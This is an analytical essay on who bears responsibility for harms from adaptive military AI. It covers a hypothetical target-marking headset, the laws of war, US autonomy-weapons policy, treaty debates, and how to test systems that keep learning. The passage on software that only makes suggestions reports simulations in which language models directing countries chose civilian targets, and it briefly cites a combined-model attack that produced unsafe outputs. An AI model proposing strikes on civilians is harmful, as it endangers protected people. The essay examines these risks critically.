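Sparrow compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act independently enough to reduce their commander's responsibility but are not fully responsible themselves. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) traces the slightly older term "responsibility gap" to a 2004 paper by Andreas Matthias, and notes that philosophers now also apply it to people and AI working together.

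The argument may not extend to a soldier with a headset. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, warn that a criticism of one type of military AI will not always apply to another. Sparrow's candidates for responsibility do not include a soldier who pulls the trigger, because the weapons he discusses do not need one. The squad leader is an obvious fourth candidate, so at first sight there is no gap in responsibility.

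#### A display trained on the soldier's own habits

When military AI adapts to an individual soldier, her responsibility for her actions becomes harder to judge. Suppose a future headset records where a squad leader looks. Over two months it learns that she checks roofs first, and it begins to mark people on roofs sooner and people in the street later. In one village it marks a man on a roof who is holding a wrench. The squad leader fires at him before the headset has marked a woman below, who is waving to show that he is harmless.

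The developers can say they never chose to make the headset favour roofs, which is the defence in Sparrow's third step. The squad leader's commander approved the headset in its original state and didn't know what hers had learned since. The squad leader followed equipment that the army had ordered her to wear, and didn't know that it had changed what she noticed.

The headset learned its bias from the soldier's own habits, but she is responsible for it only so far as she knew that her glances were training it and could have corrected the result. People do answer for habits they have knowingly built up, such as looking at a phone while driving. But she checked roofs in April because there was a sniper in the area, not to train the headset. If the army told her that the display was learning from her and gave her a way to reset it, much of the responsibility is hers. If it didn't, most of it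 belongs to the people who issued the display without explaining it.

Sparrow's conclusion that nobody is responsible doesn't follow here, because several people each did something open to criticism. Proving who is responsible is the harder problem, because an investigator would need records of what the display showed at that moment, what it left out and how the original version would have differed. Without those records, everyone can plausibly blame someone else.

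The result may then be unfair to the soldier. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash, for operators who take the blame for systems they had little control over. The private in the doorway could easily become one, because investigators would record that he pulled the trigger and might never ask how much he could have judged in one second.

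#### Commanders, developers and the state

The most common reply to Sparrow rejects his fourth step. It holds that a commander who sends out a weapon knowing he can't predict its behaviour can answer for that choice, as can someone who fires artillery into fog. In 2013 the military lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher similarly argued that a person is still responsible when nobody controls a particular attack. Commanders can also impose limits, such as forbidding an armed robot to fire inside the village. This reply works well if the risk was foreseeable, but it is weaker if the army told the commander that the system was safe or if the system changed after he approved it.

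Developers are responsible for faults they should have found and for known risks they did not disclose, but in the United States victims have little chance of winning compensation from them. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that a contractor is not liable for a design defect in military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew of. It is uncertain how that rule would apply to behaviour a headset learned in the field, since nobody wrote a specification for it.

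A state is responsible under international law for violations by its armed forces, and it may owe compensation even if no individual is guilty of a crime. Sparrow could object that compensation is no substitute for holding a person responsible for a killing. To meet that objection, the philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a senior officer or official formally accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Someone who expected to face punishment would probably ask harder questions before agreeing. But it is debatable whether accepting responsibility in advance can make a person blameworthy for something he could neither foresee nor prevent.

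Sparrow's first step is also open to doubt. Careful soldiers sometimes kill civilians through honest and reasonable mistakes, and few people conclude that a war is unjust because no one is to blame for those deaths. Sparrow can reply that in such cases an investigator can still question the soldier and judge how careful they were.

### What the law asks of the person who fires

The law of armed conflict places its duties on people, so a soldier can't transfer them to software. She may direct an attack only at combatants, civilians directly taking part in the fighting, and military objectives. She must not attack if she expects civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the direct military advantage. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and must cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected. The first Additional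 Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires them to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt. The United States has not ratified that protocol but accepts many of its targeting rules. Under the 2023 revision of the Pentagon's law-of-war manual, decision-makers are to presume that people are civilians unless the available information indicates otherwise.

The law judges the soldier by what she knew or reasonably should have known at the time, including about her equipment. A soldier who knew that most marks in the village were on unarmed people could not reasonably identify an enemy by a mark alone. If the army never told her this, her mistake is easier to excuse, and the people who withheld the information bear more responsibility.

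What is "feasible" depends on the circumstances. A private who sees a rifle swing towards him doesn't have to wait for the drone operator's assessment. But if the figure in the doorway is doing nothing threatening, the three-second limit comes only from the fear that he might attack, and taking cover may give the private time to look again.

An unlawful or mistaken killing is not always a war crime. To convict someone of attacking civilians under the statute of the International Criminal Court, prosecutors must prove that the person intended to attack civilians. Someone who honestly believed a villager was a fighter would usually lack that intent, even if the belief came from a false mark on a display. Misleading displays could therefore lead to many wrongful deaths for which few people are criminally responsible.

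### What US policy requires

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is the Department of Defense's *Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve every attack. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive never makes clear what level is appropriate or who decides.

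Senior officials must review the most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, as Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, explained in Breaking Defense (2023). The deputy secretary can waive either review for urgent military need.

The directive's coverage depends on who selects the target. According to DefenseScoop (2023), a semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further human input, even if an operator can override it. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may mark possible targets for an operator, as long as the operator still chooses which to attack. The directive excludes systems that are not weapons.

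| Equipment | Position under the 2023 directive |
|---|---|
| Planning assistant that ranks the road and the ditch | Outside, because it is not a weapon system |
| Headset that marks people but has no link to a weapon | Probably outside, for the same reason |
| Target cueing built into a weapon's sight | Probably covered, as part of a semi-autonomous weapon |
| Drone that homes in on a target its pilot selected | Covered as semi-autonomous |
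| Robot that selects and fires while a soldier can stop it | Covered as autonomous, with the two reviews unless an exemption or waiver applies |

If a headset marks people and also shows the view from the wearer's rifle sight, as IVAS did, a lawyer could treat it and the rifle as one weapon system or as separate equipment. Either way, the equipment is outside the category that requires the two reviews because the soldier chooses the target, and nobody has to show that three seconds is long enough for her to choose.

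CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, calls for a wider definition that would cover any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, including software that only sends commands to a separate weapon. The definition would include a program that assigns targets to drones by itself. As worded, it would still exclude a planning assistant that waits for a person's approval.

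Software that only makes suggestions can still propose unlawful attacks. Drinkall had three language models direct simulated countries through 90 crises, and all three selected civilian targets in some of them. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. These models are now old, and no person reviewed their choices, but the gap suggests that an army's choice of model affects how many such strikes its software will propose.

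#### The update ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an updated directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. Public sources do not make clear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so the 2023 directive is the best available guide to what US policy requires in December 2026. Just Security urged the Pentagon to use the update to tighten its definitions, because people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons.

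The memorandum mainly aims to speed up AI adoption. It makes commanders at every level accountable, but that passage covers free speech, privacy and unlawful surveillance, not mistaken attacks. It also requires AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed"; for a headset, that action has to come before the soldier fires.

Congress may define human judgement more precisely. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved draft rules, described in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Operators would have to be able to supervise the systems, stop them and take manual control. The systems would also have to record the data and logic behind each target selection. An investigator would need these records in the case of the adapted headset. In the same draft,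 the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. The draft would bind the Pentagon only if it became part of the final act.

### The dispute over new international limits

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The treaty would restrict other autonomous weapons, for example by limiting where and for how long they operate and by requiring that a person can intervene in time. The armed robot in the village would be illegal if it chose its own human targets, but the headset would remain legal because the soldier does the shooting.

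More than 120 governments, including Austria, Mexico and the Philippines, support a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Many want a similar mix of bans and restrictions. They argue that existing law assumes a human judgement that these weapons remove, and that it is easier to agree limits before armies depend on a weapon. Governments did this in 1995, when they banned blinding lasers before any army had made them standard equipment.

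The United States, Russia, India and Israel have opposed a new treaty, arguing broadly that existing law is sufficient. American officials have argued that autonomy can make attacks more precise and so spare civilians. The United States instead promoted a non-binding declaration on the military use of AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. According to Kahn and colleagues, the declaration calls for governments to train personnel well enough to reduce automation bias. It is one of the few international texts that directly address the individual soldier using AI, but it has no means of enforcement.

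China nominally supports a ban, but only on weapons that have several extreme features at once, such as being impossible to switch off and learning in ways that exceed human expectations. An army could avoid such a ban by adding an off switch.

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted by 166 to 3 for further talks on lethal autonomous weapons, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. The main negotiations take place in a separate UN forum that works by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have still not agreed on a definition of these weapons.

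A ban would also be hard to verify. The only difference between a robot that waits for approval and one that doesn't may be a single software setting, which an army could change after an inspection. Supporters reply that a ban would still influence what law-abiding armies buy and how they train. But Bondar and Mande point out that Russia is already using autonomous weapons in Ukraine and learning from every engagement. They want the United States to start experimenting now in its own training exercises.

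## Testing a system that keeps changing

An army normally approves equipment after testing a few examples, then issues thousands of identical copies. This procedure doesn't suit a headset that adapts to its wearer. If testers pass the squad leader's headset in April and it learns from her patrols until June, nobody has tested the version she wears in June. It also differs from every other headset in the squad, because each one has learned from a different person.

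### How many trials it takes

Suppose the headset warns of attack drones, and the army wants to be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than one in 1,000. If it missed exactly one in 1,000, its chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a miss would be 0.999ⁿ. Testers need enough trials to bring that chance down to 5 per cent:

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

About 3,000 trials without a miss would therefore support the claim. A single miss would raise the number to about 4,740.

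Nine separately adapted headsets would need 27,000 trials if testers could not pool the results. At a minute per trial, that is 450 hours, and the headsets would have to stop learning during testing. Good equipment can also fail such a test. A headset that misses one drone in 10,000 misses a tenth as many as the army allows, but it has only a 74 per cent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a miss. The chance that nine such headsets would all pass is about 7 per cent.

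The trials also have to be independent. If testers run 30 scenes 100 times each, and the software always does the same thing in the same scene, that counts as only 30 trials. Thirty successes show only that the software fails in fewer than about one scene in ten. A headset that learns during the test creates a different problem, because each trial changes the software tested in the next.

### When testers can pool results

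Pooling trials is easiest to justify for a function that adaptation cannot affect. If all nine headsets run the same drone-warning software, and nothing they learn about their wearers can influence it, 3,000 trials spread across them count as a test of one system. Engineers would have to show that the warnings are unaffected by what each headset learns. They would not be if, for example, a learned setting moved them to the edge of the display, even if the detection software stayed the same.

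Testers can also pool results if the army only wants to know the squad's average, but an average can hide one bad headset. Suppose eight headsets never miss and the ninth misses one drone in 200. The squad's average is one miss in 1,800, which meets the requirement, even though the ninth headset misses five times as often as the limit allows. With 333 trials per headset, testers would have a 19 per cent chance of seeing no misses.

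If engineers restrict adaptation to a known range, testers can try the extremes instead of every soldier's version. Three settings, each with a lowest and a highest value, give eight combinations, which need 24,000 trials at 3,000 each. That saves little for a squad of nine, but the same trials would cover a company of 120 soldiers, whose headsets would need 360,000 trials if tested separately. This method assumes that the software performs worst at the extremes, so testers would also have to check some settings in the middle.

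### The 2026 study of agents in military command

In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents meant to scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examined how much such testing could establish.

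The researchers screened 26 documents, mostly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 testing practices. They identified the assumptions about the system under test that underlie these practices, then compared them with seven properties of agents, such as memory that lasts from one session to the next. They also interviewed about a dozen specialists, whom they found through personal contacts.

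The study identified eight assumptions that testers make and concluded that agents weaken all of them. For instance, testers assume that repeated trials are independent, that the system's objective stays fixed, and that old results remain valid until somebody declares a change. The last assumption matters most for adaptation. In one of the study's hypothetical cases, an assistant maintains a picture of the ships around a naval force. When the watch changes, the next officer inherits the sensor reports and the assistant's inferences, with nothing to tell them apart. The assistant behaves differently because of what it has stored, but its version number is the same, so nothing triggers a retest. A planning assistant that kept notes on the squad leader's patrols would create the same problem.

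Richard and colleagues conclude that a system can pass every required test without giving an army good reason to trust it in use. They think testers can still support narrower claims, for example that an agent works acceptably in one defined role under stated conditions. Some of the evidence would have to come from use, so officials would keep renewing their approval, put expiry dates on evidence and make someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

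The study included no tests. It inferred the weaknesses from descriptions of agents and testing methods, and it acknowledges that classified or informal practice may already fill some of the gaps. It also left out conventional machine learning, so its findings apply more directly to the planning assistant than to target cueing. The study is useful for finding missing evidence, but it can't show how often agents fail.

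### Controlling what changes

Engineers can limit what the headset may learn. Similarly, American regulators can approve a defined range of changes to a medical device in advance. An army might let the headset adjust its text size, the timing of messages and the order of marks, but not its drone warnings or its choice of whom to mark. But a small permitted change can have a large effect. For example, the headset that learned to mark roofs first might still mark everyone, but reach the man with the wrench too late to stop the squad leader from firing at him. Tighter limits reduce that risk, but also the benefit of adapting.

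Another precaution is to freeze learning during missions. The display then follows the same rules throughout a patrol, and an investigator can establish which version the soldier was using. But a frozen headset can't adapt to a new enemy tactic until the squad gets back, and a squad with nine headsets still has nine different versions. The freeze also has to include the planning assistant's memory. As Richard and colleagues point out, this may remove the ability the army wanted, since the assistant is little help in the afternoon if it can't retain the morning's reports.

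Retesting after each update takes little work if a computer can do it. At one second per scene, replaying 3,000 recorded scenes through all nine headsets' software would take seven and a half hours. This would catch serious faults but could easily miss small ones. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from one miss in 1,000 to two, testers would need about 23,500 independent trials of each version. Running both versions on the same scenes would reduce that number. Developers may also tune software to a familiar set of scenes, so the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for testers, requires some test data that developers never see. Replaying recordings also can't test how a soldier would react to the changed display.

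Monitoring can find problems that appear only in use. Richard and colleagues describe keeping a frozen copy of the approved system and regularly giving it a sample of the data the fielded system receives. If the squad leader's headset marks people in the street two seconds later than the copy does, engineers can see that it has drifted, but they still have to decide whether the difference is a fault or a useful adaptation. If both versions miss a gunman, comparing them won't expose the error. A monitor that keeps updating its definition of normal can also overlook a slow decline, so it needs a fixed reference.

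If something goes wrong, the army can return the headset to a known version. A reset is quick, but it removes good learning along with bad, and the older version may not suit the current enemy well. A reset may also leave mistakes on other headsets. Suppose the squad leader's planning assistant wrongly noted that the ditch was safe and sent the note to the other eight headsets. Resetting hers leaves eight copies, and any of them could send the note back. Richard and colleagues report that current agent designs often have trouble correcting information once it has spread this way.

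These methods work best in combination, with stricter controls on the functions that could do the most harm.

| Headset function | What may change | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Drone warning | Nothing, except in an army-wide update | One pooled test of about 3,000 trials for each update |
| Order in which marks appear | A narrow range, between patrols only | Trials with soldiers at both extremes, and comparison with a frozen copy |
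| Order of suggested routes | Learned preferences, between patrols only | Overnight replay, with a reset available |
| Planning assistant's notes | New notes at any time | A source and expiry date on every note, and corrections that reach every copy |

### What US rules require after a change

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons requires more testing when a weapon changes after its initial operational test. Testers must check that the change has not degraded critical safety features and look for new "operating states", conditions the system could not previously be in. The Pentagon's test office can order further tests of each new state, and may require a new operational test of the whole system if the rules for moving between states change. The military service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings that call for retesting,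 even if its software stays the same.

An autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take it outside its earlier approval. Before the weapon is fielded, officials must also confirm that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

Like the rest of the directive, the retesting rules probably don't cover a headset that is separate from the rifle. It is also unclear how they apply to a system that learns during use. The directive calls for "appropriate" testing of "any further changes to the system". Read literally, that includes anything a rifle sight learns on patrol, but officials could decide that very little testing is appropriate.

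The 2024 manual also covers AI-enabled equipment that isn't a weapon. It requires testers to study how a system's behaviour changes as it learns in use. But it excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature, so it doesn't yet cover a planning assistant built on a language model. Immature test methods are also a problem for the Pentagon's developmental testers, who test equipment while engineers are still working on it. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* describes the methods and tools for assessing AI as "still emerging".

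In June 2026 the White House ordered a rewrite of the weapons directive, which could weaken the retesting rules. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary what would protect troops if the new version shortened testing. Outsiders can't easily judge how well the existing rules work, because the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies them to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

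### Deciding what counts as a pass

The calculation of 3,000 trials depends on a limit chosen beforehand, in this case one miss in 1,000. The DoD Inspector General found that the Army had set no comparable minimum for soldiers' acceptance of the IVAS headset. The auditors examined answers to 56 survey questions from a test in April 2021 and warned that the Army could waste up to $21.88 billion on a headset soldiers might not want to use. Programme officials had told the auditors that soldiers wouldn't use IVAS unless they loved it.

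The Army's acquisition chief objected that $21.88 billion was the contract's ceiling over ten years and included possible sales to other services and foreign buyers. He also argued that soldiers' acceptance is a poor basis for deciding on production, because soldiers at first disliked night-vision goggles, machine guns and the motor vehicles that replaced horses, and because their ratings can depend on tiredness or the weather. The auditors replied that each programme could choose its own level of acceptance, provided it was specific and measurable. The acquisition chief agreed with one of their three recommendations, to verify soldiers' acceptance before production, and partly agreed with another. But he did not commit the Army to defining measurable levels, so the auditors listed all three as unresolved when they published their findings in April 2022.

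The Army was right that soldiers' acceptance of a headset is no substitute for its performance. This matters more with an adaptive headset, which could raise its ratings by learning what its wearer likes to see. But a minimum acceptance level set beforehand would still have forced officials to explain why they were continuing with a headset that soldiers rejected. Testers also need to set limits for missed warnings, wrong engagements and other important results before they see the data.

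### Testing the soldier and the software together

Parts that pass their tests separately can fail together. Richard and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time by combining two AI models, but less than 3 per cent of the time by attacking either model alone. A soldier and a headset can also work badly together, for example if the headset marks objects correctly but the marks draw her eyes away from something the software can't detect. The 2024 manual therefore requires testers to evaluate people and machines as a team, including their accuracy, response time and workload.

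#### Joint performance

A good trial would compare squads with adapted headsets, standard headsets and no headsets. Testers would count the enemies each squad found and the people it wrongly engaged, and record how long it took. Comparing the two headset groups would isolate the effect of adaptation, which most of the Augmented Cognition trials couldn't do. If both versions did equally well, the army could turn off adaptation and avoid most of the problem of approving a system that keeps changing.

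#### Recovery from machine error

Testers should also make the headset fail on purpose, such as by freezing the map or recommending a flooded ditch, then measure how many soldiers notice and how long they take to recover. Richard and colleagues review research suggesting that more automation improves routine performance but leaves people less able to recover when the automation fails.

The planted errors have to be rare, since soldiers who see one every few minutes will stay unusually alert. Testers could give each of 100 soldiers a single error late in a long exercise. If 70 caught it, the true detection rate would probably lie between about 60 and 80 per cent. That is precise enough to reveal a serious weakness, but not to compare two similar headsets. Testers should also record when and why soldiers reject the software's advice, because a high approval rate alone can mean either that the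 advice is good or that soldiers have stopped checking it.

#### Performance after the aid is removed

A headset can run out of power, break or lose its data link, and by then its wearer may have lost some of the skills it replaced. Some of the closest evidence comes from medicine. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to mark possible growths during colonoscopies. When doctors worked without the software, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of examinations before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The researchers didn't assign doctors or patients at random, so other changes may explain part of the fall.

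Relying on automation weakens some skills more than others. In a 2014 simulator study, Stephen Casner and colleagues found that airline pilots who had long used automation could still fly by hand fairly well but had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. A squad leader who has relied on the map in her headset might still shoot well but get lost without it.

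Losing some skill doesn't necessarily make the headset a bad purchase. Suppose a squad finds 80 per cent of hidden enemies before it gets headsets, 95 per cent with them, and 70 per cent when they fail after two months of use. If they work 90 per cent of the time, the squad finds

0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 70 = 92.5 per cent.

On these figures, the headsets improve the average as long as they work more than 40 per cent of the time. But an enemy who can jam them will choose when, so the squad may be at 70 per cent in its most dangerous fight. To measure the loss of skill, testers would need to assess squads before they receive the headsets and again without them two months later. They would also need to assess squads that had trained for the same two months without headsets. They could then test how much skill regular practice without the headsets preserves.

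Testers should also measure what happens when a soldier gets a replacement for an adaptive headset. If the squad leader's headset breaks, the new one may arrive in its standard state, marking the street as early as the roofs. It would work as approved, but she would have spent two months getting used to a headset that behaved differently.
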